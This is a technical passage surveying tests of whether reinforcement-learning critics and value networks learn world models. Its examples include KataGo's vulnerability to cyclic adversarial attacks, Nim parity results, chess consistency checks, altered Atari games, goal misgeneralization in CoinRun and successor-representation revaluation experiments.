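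Suau and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small maze with two goals. A green or purple signal, shown only at the start, indicates which goal gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. The agent can remember the signal. Once trained, it takes one path after green and the other after purple, so it can infer the colour from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal.

They then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents at first improved on this version during training, but their returns fell once they settled on fixed routes. The same happened in two other small environments, with results averaged over ten random seeds. In one of these, the observation showed the full state, but the agent could still learn to ignore its row because it never left the top one.

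More varied experience usually helped. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, a Q-learning method that reuses stored experience from earlier policies. These agents did well in the altered mazes when they stored 100,000 steps, but got worse over time when they stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but not in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door.

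The result of a state edit can depend on which checkpoint researchers test. To check what an agent had learned, researchers switched the colour of the remembered signal, left everything else alone and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a large effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps this effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start.

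Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives a formula for the effect on values. If a critic ignores part of the state, its value for a set of features is the average over all states that share them, weighted by how often the policy visits each:

$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid \Phi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

In Key2Door, an agent that chooses the best action half the time has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the square before the door, and one that chooses it 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of visits. A critic that used only the location would then value the square at 0.994, although the correct value without the key is about 0.68. Training would hardly penalize this error because the agent almost never arrives without the key.

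The critic's use of inventory in Crafter could partly be a case of policy confounding. Under the game's rules, an agent with an iron pickaxe must already have mined iron, but it doesn't need to have eaten a cow, slept or defeated a zombie. The trained agent has usually done these things by then, so the critic may treat the pickaxe as a sign that the agent has already collected those rewards.

Suppose an agent rushed to make an iron pickaxe and still had three such rewards available, 10, 20 and 30 steps away. Together they would be worth $0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} \approx 2.46$. A critic that associated the pickaxe with a nearly finished game would give a much lower estimate. That low estimate wouldn't be a failure of learning, since the observation doesn't show whether the agent has ever eaten a cow. But it would show that the inventory heuristic reflects how this agent plays as well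 as the rules of the game.

As a test, researchers could let a different agent play the opening and then hand the game over to the agent being tested. Witty and colleagues used such handovers, which they call "agent swaps", to reach states that an agent wouldn't reach by itself. Ideally, the first agent would collect the achievements in an unusual order.

It is unclear how serious policy confounding is in Crafter. Suau and colleagues built their environments to expose it and leave open how common it is in realistic ones. Crafter's changing maps and PPO's bonus for varied actions give the agent broader experience than a small maze would. But Suau found that PPO agents coped worse with altered mazes when training rescaled the advantages in each batch, as most PPO implementations do. All these experiments measured how agents act, so the argument about critics rests on the formula.

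### A procedure for state edits

1. **Write down the orderings first.** Researchers should fix the orderings, exclusions and minimum difference before running the critic, and report every test. If explanations found afterwards count, like the one for the stone result, almost no result can go against the claim. One option is to design the tests on half of the recorded games and run them on the other half.

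2. **Use neutral replacements.** Replacing water with grass removes a drink, but Hafner notes that zombies and cows live in grassland, so it may also suggest danger or food. The added danger would matter most when health is low, which could produce part of the expected ordering by accident. Sand is a useful alternative for water, and bare path for diamonds. A result is more convincing if it holds for several replacements. Researchers should also make some irrelevant edits, such as changing one distant patch of ground, to see how much the estimate moves anyway.

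3. **Include distant states and unsuccessful games.** The tests should go beyond the step before a reward. They should include diamonds several steps away, some of them behind water or lava, and games in which the agent never collected one.

4. **Edit the world and simulate the returns.** The achievement record should match the edited inventory. The critic's change in value should then match the change in average return in size as well as direction. This also covers cases where the correct ordering is hard to work out by hand, such as water for a thirsty agent in full health.

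5. **Run baseline critics on the same edits.** An additive critic can be a linear regression from the 1,345 observation entries to the recorded returns. A nearest-neighbour critic finds the recorded states most similar to the edited one and averages the returns that followed. Its measure of similarity needs care, because one inventory entry hardly matters among 1,345. Comparing activations in the critic's last hidden layer may work better. (Witty and colleagues measured distance this way, and their agent did worst in edited states far from its training data.) An untrained network with the same architecture gives a more realistic chance level than independent random values. The trained critic's score is impressive only to the extent that it beats all three.

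6. **Train several agents.** To measure variation between agents, researchers should train with different random seeds and treat each agent as a single data point. At the speed Matthews and colleagues report, 10 billion steps take less than ten hours on one GPU, so ten agents would take about four days.

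## Checking values against known endings in Go and Nim

A simulated return shows how an agent's own games turn out from a given position. In some positions, we can know the result without playing on. In Nim a formula gives the winner, and in Go an expert can sometimes see that a group of stones has no escape. Researchers can compare the network's value estimate with that known result. The comparison is most informative in positions that self-play rarely produces, where the network can't rely on having seen which shapes usually win.

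A known result usually assumes best play by both sides, while a value network learns from games its program plays against itself. If both copies of the program miss the same winning move, the network can correctly predict who would win their game even though its estimate is wrong for best play.

### KataGo's forecast of the final board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group. At the end, each player scores one for every point they occupy or surround.

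The open-source program KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In addition to a value, its network has an *ownership* output, which estimates who will hold each point of the board when the game ends. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the loss for this output as

$$-w_o \sum_{l} \sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

Here $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up holding point $l$, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The network's estimate is $\hat{o}(l,p)$, and the weight $w_o$ is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board. If Black ends up holding a point, an estimate of 0.9 for Black adds 0.1 to the loss before weighting, and an estimate of 0.01 adds 4.6.

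Wu added the ownership output to speed up learning. A wrong ownership estimate shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which can't be determined from a loss alone. Without this output and a similar one for the score, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

The ownership map forecasts the final state, which an ordinary critic does not do. It still isn't a world model in the strict sense, because it skips the moves in between and doesn't take an action as input. It also treats each point separately. If two evenly matched groups are in a race that exactly one will survive, the map shows 0.5 for both, just as it would if the two groups had an even chance of living or dying together.

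In terms of value equivalence, the map adds 361 value functions, one for each point. They all belong to the same policy, so they still can't determine the game's rules.

### Groups that loop back on themselves

The best-known failure of a strong value network involves large groups that form a ring. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, already far beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million.

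The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It starts a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones. Then it slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved its ring at any point up to move 189 with moves that a beginner with a few months' experience might find.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

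Some of that confidence was justified, because KataGo really was winning as long as it could still save the ring. A Go expert on the team examined two sets of 25 lost games to find KataGo's last chance to save it. On average, that chance came 6.4 moves before the capture in games where KataGo searched less, and 8.4 moves before in games where it searched ten million positions. An estimate that drops one move before the capture is therefore several moves late.

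Even then, 99% might be an accurate forecast of self-play, because a second copy of KataGo might also miss the capture. Researchers could check this by having two copies play on from the lost positions.

The late correction is also weak evidence that the network understands capture. KataGo's search applies the exact rules, so it can find a capture one move away even if the value network can't. More search helps. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win against an earlier version of the attacker. KataGo found a winning move in none of them with 1,600 positions searched, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games where KataGo had searched a million, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

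### Edits that break the ring

Wang and colleagues also edited board states by changing or moving one or two stones so that the group no longer formed a complete ring. The edits did not affect the safety of any group or the best next move, and they changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, run without search, gave very different values before and after the edit.

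The researchers then compared the network's activations for these pairs. In layer 26, a few channels (sets of activations with one number per board point) differed strongly across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. As a control, they made a similar edit to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. The same channels also changed in a version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions.

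This is good evidence that the channels are connected to the error. But Wang and colleagues compared activations without replacing them, so the experiment doesn't show that these channels cause the wrong value.

### Training against the attack

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from cyclic positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against them. They also tested their own defence, in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

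The table gives the results for cyclic attacks. The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The defended networks were harder to beat, but they had not learned to judge cyclic groups in general. After nine rounds, the network lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The attackers that beat it used rings with a different size, position or interior. People find these variations no harder to defend against than the original.

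*Adversarial policies in Go* lists five strong programs besides KataGo that lose to cyclic attacks, including Leela Zero and FineArt. All five use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can combine information from anywhere on the board. The program reached professional level but was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

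No one seems to have published an attack on KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness. The older results suggest that a fair test would need a newly trained attacker. Researchers still use KataGo as a reference. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, place random stones on the board and use the change in the ownership map to measure how strongly different areas depend on each other. They checked the map against Leela Zero, which is reasonable for ordinary positions but can't rule out an error that both programs make.

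### No model of capture, or a limited one

KataGo may never have learned how capture works. The rule is the same for a group of any shape, so a network that had learned it should have no special difficulty with rings. The results of the extra training support this interpretation, because if each new kind of ring needs its own examples, the network seems to be learning a list of dangerous shapes.

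Another possibility is that the network works out whether a group is safe by a method that fails on rings. Go programmers have suggested that a convolutional network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This would count each liberty once in a group without a loop, but in a ring the total can come back round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might register as having twelve. Large rings are so rare in normal games that training would hardly penalise the mistake.

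This account is incomplete. KataGo's input already includes some information about liberties, and the transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the only cause.

I find the second interpretation more convincing because the failure is so specific. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, which would be hard if it couldn't judge captures in ordinary fights. Researchers could also test the counting account by checking whether the network values a ring with six liberties like an open group with more than six.

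If this interpretation is right, KataGo has what Li and colleagues call a local world model. But it would be a model of which groups are safe, and the network could have it without representing what the board looks like after a capture.

### Nim and the parity rule

Judging a Go position takes an expert, but simple arithmetic gives the winner of any Nim position. Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

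To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, that player can win. Here the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. Any reply changes one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again, and can repeat this until they take the last counter.

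This calculation is the *exclusive-or* of the heap sizes, also called the *nim-sum*. In this example, $3 \oplus 4 \oplus 5 = 2$. The player to move is losing if the nim-sum is zero. The rule depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even.

Parity is hard to learn from examples because knowing part of the position may not help at all. Suppose one heap is hidden and equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7. If the visible heaps are 4 and 5, their nim-sum is 1, so the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap holds 1. If the visible heaps are 4 and 6, the hidden heap must hold 2. The chance that the player to move is losing is 1/8 in both cases, and it would be the same for any other visible heaps of up to 7. In chess, an extra queen on the visible half of a board would make winning more likely, so a network can begin with rough cues and refine them.

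### What value networks learned about Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth with 11 and the seventh with 13. They counted a value as correct if it was positive for a winning position or negative for a losing one. They tested every position in the five-heap game and 10,000 random positions in each of the larger games.

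Accuracy reached 90% with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven. Zhou and Riis conclude that the largest network did no better than guessing.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, the first four can have any of $2 \times 4 \times 6 \times 8 = 384$ combinations of sizes, and for each combination exactly one size of the last heap makes the nim-sum zero. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are therefore losing. A network that always answered "win" would also be right 90% of the time. The same calculation for the larger boards gives:

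| Heaps | Positions | Losing positions | Accuracy of always answering "win" | Accuracy of the value network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3,840 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 7.5% | 92.5% | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 6.4% | 93.6% | About 50% |

If the random positions were an even sample, the two larger networks did much worse than this constant answer. This is probably because the two players alternate, so the positions in each training game get roughly equal numbers of win and loss labels. A network that has learned nothing from such data outputs values near zero, and their signs are right about half the time. With seven heaps, the network did give near-zero values to the positions after every opening move.

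To judge the five-heap network, we would need its accuracy on losing positions alone. In Zhou and Riis's printed examples, the value networks correctly rate a position as lost twice, once with five heaps and once with six. Both positions come right after the winning opening move, so self-play must reach them very often. The networks could therefore have simply stored their values.

In a Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. Taking nine counters from it and leaving one loses, but the network gave that move a value of 0.62.

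In one of two controls in the January 2026 version of the paper, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks for five-heap Nim with lookup tables. The table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the policy network, while the table of values only matched the value network. This is evidence that parity makes moves hard to learn, but not that it makes values hard to learn.

In the other control, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds of training. This makes it unlikely that a faulty training procedure caused the poor results in ordinary Nim.

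Winning games doesn't require accurate values everywhere. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer games towards positions it plays well. The seven-heap Nim program got better at beating its earlier versions while its value network's accuracy stayed at about 50%.

The Nim results come from one type of network, an LSTM, so they don't rule out that another kind of value network could learn the game. An LSTM reads the heaps in order, although the order makes no difference in Nim. The researchers suggest that a design that ignores the order might do better.

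### Consistency checks without a known outcome

Even when nobody knows who is winning, the rules can imply that two positions must have the same value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program searched 400 positions for each evaluation, so the results describe the network and search together.

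| Check | What should stay the same | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated or mirrored board | The value, if there are no pawns or castling rights | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | The value before and after the program's preferred move, approximately | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | The value before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
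| Swapped colours | The value for the player to move | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The forced-move check is the Bellman equation for a state with one action, no immediate reward and no discount. In one failure of the recommended-move check, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended.

Large failures were rare, and the rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. For rotated and mirrored boards, the researchers took the largest difference across seven versions of each position, which raises the failure rate. Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But an algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

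Later work on the chess engine Stockfish shows that the results of these checks depend heavily on the setup. An earlier study had found many inconsistencies at a shallow search depth. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those inconsistencies, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. It concludes that such tests are not yet an effective way to find Stockfish's faults.

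*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar checks to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by rotating 500 pawnless chess positions by 180 degrees. The best model evaluated the original and rotated positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often called the rotated positions illegal. The result shows that a system can evaluate chess positions without treating equivalent ones alike, although these models aren't value networks trained on returns.

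A value network that gives exact values for best play must pass all of these checks, apart from small differences after a recommended move. Some of the checks are less strict for values under a particular policy. For example, an agent that plays worse on a rotated board really does have a lower expected return there. Failing a check also doesn't prove that the network has no model of the game. A chess network might look ahead, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports for one policy network, and still compute slightly inconsistent values from what it finds.

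Passing, however, is easy. A network that always outputs zero passes every check, and one that only counts material passes the rotation and colour checks. A program can also average its outputs over rotated copies of the board, as KataGo does with its move probabilities, so that the outputs for rotated boards agree whether or not they are right.

KataGo's games against the cyclic attacker show why known endings are still necessary. While its estimate stayed above 99%, each value nearly matched the next, even in the last few moves when the ring was already lost. Comparing successive values would have revealed no problem until the estimate collapsed. The Bellman equation relates each value to the ones that follow, so a series of values can be consistent but wrong until the game produces a result.

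## Changing the game after training

State edits and known endings test a network on positions from a game whose rules stay the same. Researchers can also change the game itself, for example by moving the reward, altering the opponent's behaviour or recolouring the screen, and then test a network trained on the original version.

Two explanations can make the same predictions for everything the network encountered in training but different predictions for the new game. *CoinRun* (2023) states this formally for rewards. An agent may act as if it were maximising some reward $R'$ in both versions of a game, even though doing so maximises the true reward $R$ only in the training version.

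What a failure means depends on what changed:

| Change | Example | Effect on the correct values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | All the cars in a road-crossing game turn black | None, if the agent plays as before |
| Rules | The opponent stops moving | They change, and a perfect model of the old rules now makes wrong predictions |
| Reward | A diamond pays 5 instead of 1 | They change, but the transition function doesn't |

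A network could have an excellent model of the original game and still fail when the rules change without warning. A change is a fair test only if success requires only what the network should have learned from the original game. The new game must still be winnable with the information on the screen and offer the rewards the agent earned before.

### Pong with a hidden or motionless opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which agents follow the opponent's paddle. They had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses its action with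 a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

To see why this worked, the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

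They then tested trained agents on two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, so only the picture changes. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which changes the transition function, because the opponent's behaviour is part of it. In NoEnemy, the readable agent and ordinary pixel-based agents both fell to the level of random play.

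NoEnemy is a fair test by the standard above because the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well. The readable agent learned to play both normal Pong and NoEnemy when the researchers removed the opponent from its inputs.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, extended the approach to 50 variations of 16 Atari games. The games' source code isn't openly available, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. Finding the right values to overwrite takes some investigation. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

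In LazyEnemy, the PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 (the worst possible score is −21). PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game isn't harder to learn.

### Simplified games and human players

If an agent does badly in an altered game, the new game may just be harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on changes that should make games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. They tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on 17 games, and each agent played each version 30 times.

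They also recruited about 130 people to check that the changes really were simplifications. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games in this study. The exceptions were BankHeist, where the change added police cars, and Ms. Pacman, where it altered the maze.

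The table gives scores before and after the change for three of the agents and for the human players:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
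| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The comparison with humans concerns how much scores changed when the game was altered, not how high they were. The participants were beginners who lost heavily at Pong, and they did only slightly better than the DQN and PPO agents in the altered version.

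The lazy opponent hardly affected IMPALA, which uses a different network design. Two PPO agents that received simplified images of the objects instead of raw pixels also kept most of their ability, with scores falling from 18 or 19 to 12. Training on Pong therefore makes the shortcut available, but whether a network comes to depend on it varies with the network's design and input.

Kangaroo is a poor test of what agents know. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without the monkeys, they lose their source of points. In the *HackAtari* experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained without monkeys from the start also scored zero. A score of zero therefore shows only that the agents never learned to reach the joey, which was already clear from the original game.

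### What the critic learned in CoinRun

These results all concern how agents play. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) also looked at a critic. They use *goal misgeneralization* to mean that an agent remains competent in a changed environment but pursues the wrong goal.

Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, PPO agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The misleading correlation came from the level design, rather than from the agent's own habits as in policy confounding. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

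To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The high estimate at an end wall without a coin is a clear mistake. An agent that runs to the right and stays there will earn nothing, so the correct value is close to zero. The estimate's lack of response to coins elsewhere is harder to judge. If the agent's policy is to run past coins, seeing one shouldn't raise the value much.

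The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases, whereas an agent whose policy matched the critic would have stayed by the wall or come back to it. Although PPO trains the policy and the critic together, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

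The CoinRun critic's mistake doesn't show that it lacks a model of the game's dynamics. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and its goals to understanding the reward. A critic could represent jumps, falls and enemies correctly but be wrong about what earns reward, because a reward for touching the wall and a reward for touching the coin would have produced the same returns in training.

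Another of their games comes closer to testing a rule. In Keys and Chests, each chest pays a reward and uses up one key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A player who knew the rule would have ignored the extra keys. The researchers tested only the policy, but the same change could be used to test a critic, whose value estimate should rise with an extra key only when chests outnumber keys.

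### Poor policies and unfamiliar screens

A defender of implicit world models could reply that most of these failures have causes other than the lack of a world model. The policy may choose bad actions even when the critic's value estimates are accurate, or the network may fail to recognise what is on the screen and so give any world model it has the wrong input.

The first point is right about the PPO results in Atari, because the researchers report scores rather than value estimates. It is less convincing for DQN, which has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest Q-value. When DQN's Pong score fell from 19 to −15, its Q-values must have been ranking the actions badly.

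A critic might estimate values correctly in an altered game even if its agent plays terribly. In LazyEnemy, the PPO agent loses heavily, so its critic would be right to predict a heavy defeat. Researchers could check a critic's accuracy by comparing its estimates with actual returns, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar.

Unfamiliar input almost certainly explains the results for colour changes. Turning the boxer red left the rules of the game the same but cut the pixel-based PPO agent's score from 99 to −1. One of the PPO agents with object-based input scored 96 both before and after the change. The pixel-based agent's problem was recognising the boxer, so its drop in score doesn't show whether the network had learned the rules.

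But the object-based agents also did badly after most changes to gameplay, where recognition should have been easier. In LazyEnemy, every object looks normal, and only the combination of a still paddle and an approaching ball is new.

The direction of an agent's errors can help distinguish confusion from reliance on a cue. If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, freezing that paddle near the top of the screen should draw the agent's paddle up, and freezing it near the bottom should draw it down. Confusion alone should not produce this pattern.

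Langosco and colleagues formalise a similar idea in a small grid world. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following an arbitrary program. They put the probability of being goal-directed at 0.9999 for an agent that walked steadily to the goal's old location, and at 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting position changed. The CoinRun critic's high estimates at the bare wall are also goal-directed errors, since they occur exactly where the training cue is present and the reward is missing.

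### Revaluation tests

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be predicting the food, or it may have learned only that pressing is rewarded. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the traditional test, outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and offers the levers again without delivering any food.

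A rat that predicts which flavour each lever delivers will avoid the lever for the devalued flavour. If the rat has only a stored value for each lever, it will press both equally, because it has never pressed a lever and received food it disliked. Animals usually pass the test early in training but can fail it after extensive practice. The same could happen with game agents, which practise for millions or billions of steps.

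A version for people can change either the rewards or the order of events. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three items, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the last two items of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third items swapped. Finally, they choose between the two first items, which they haven't seen since the change. To choose well, they have to connect what they just learned with what they learned earlier.

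### Three learners and two changes

The same design works in a small game. A player starts in room L1 or R1 and walks through three rooms, L1 → L2 → L3 or R1 → R2 → R3. Opening the chest in L3 gives a reward of 10, opening the one in R3 gives a reward of 1, and then the game ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of L1 is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the value of R1 is 0.81.

Suppose three learners have mastered this game. The first stores one value per room and corrects it with temporal-difference errors. The second stores the reward in each room and a *successor representation*, which is a table of expected future visits to each room, with later visits counted for less:

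$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the player is in room $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The row for L1 contains 1 for L1 itself, 0.9 for L2, 0.81 for L3 and 0 for the rooms on the right. To get a room's value, the learner multiplies the expected visits by the rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\, r(s')$$

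For L1 this gives $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can learn the table without a transition model. After each move, the agent shifts the old room's row towards a target of one visit to the old room plus 0.9 times the new room's row.

The third learner has a transition model. It stores the reward in each room and which room follows which, and it calculates values as needed.

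After training, the contents of the two chests are swapped, and each learner plays from L2 and R2 only. The first learner lowers its value for L2 to 0.9 and raises its value for R2 to 9, but it never returns to L1 or R1, so their values stay at 8.1 and 0.81. The second learner finds that the reward at L3 is now 1, and its table immediately gives $0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$ for L1. The third learner also gets 0.81, by following the rooms from L1 to L3.

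Next, the chests are restored and the passages are swapped instead, so that L2 leads to R3 and R2 leads to L3. The learners again play from L2 and R2 only. The second learner corrects its rows for L2 and R2, but its row for L1 still predicts a visit to L3, so L1 keeps its old value of 8.1. The third learner replaces its link from L2 to L3 with one to R3 and computes a new value for L1 of $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

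| Learner | L1 and R1 after the chests swap | L1 and R1 after the passages swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored values | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |
| Transition model | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) | 0.81 and 8.1 (right) |

Adapting to a changed reward is therefore not enough to establish a world model in the strict sense. A successor representation can do it with predictions of where the policy leads, without predicting the effect of each action. (From a complete and exact table, one could calculate the policy's average transitions, because $P^\pi = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The learner doesn't do this when it evaluates a room.)

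The table also depends on the policy. Suppose L2 has a side door to a fourth room, L4, whose chest is empty, so the player never goes there. If someone puts a reward of 20 in L4, a planner that knows about the door will value L1 at $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$. The successor representation still has an entry of 0 for L4 and gives 8.1. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* lists this kind of change, called policy revaluation, as a second weakness of the method.

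Success after both changes isn't conclusive either. If the first learner remembered its old moves from L1 to L2 and trained on them again, as DQN does, it would copy the new value of L2 back to L1 and pass both tests. To test the network alone, an experimenter has to remove the old experience from the learner's memory.

### Evidence from people

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people show the pattern in the middle row of the table. In two behavioural studies, people adapted more flexibly to changes in reward than to changes in the sequence of events. The researchers conclude that a successor representation, a more sophisticated kind of habit, may underlie some human choices.

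A planner can produce the same pattern if it is slow to revise its transition model. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. If the chests in the six-room game were swapped, one visit to each would change the planner's reward estimates from 10 and 1 to 1.9 and 9.1, so it would switch to the right-hand path. If the passages were swapped instead, after one walk through each it would still give the old route a probability of 70%. It would value L1 at $0.81 \times (0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 1) = 5.9$ and R1 at 3.0, and wrongly stay on the left. After a second walk through each, the values would be 4.4 and 4.5, and it would switch.

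Researchers should therefore vary how much experience each learner gets of the change. With enough experience from L2 and R2, the slow planner gets the answer right, while the successor representation stays wrong until it visits L1 again.

### How a learner without a model can pass

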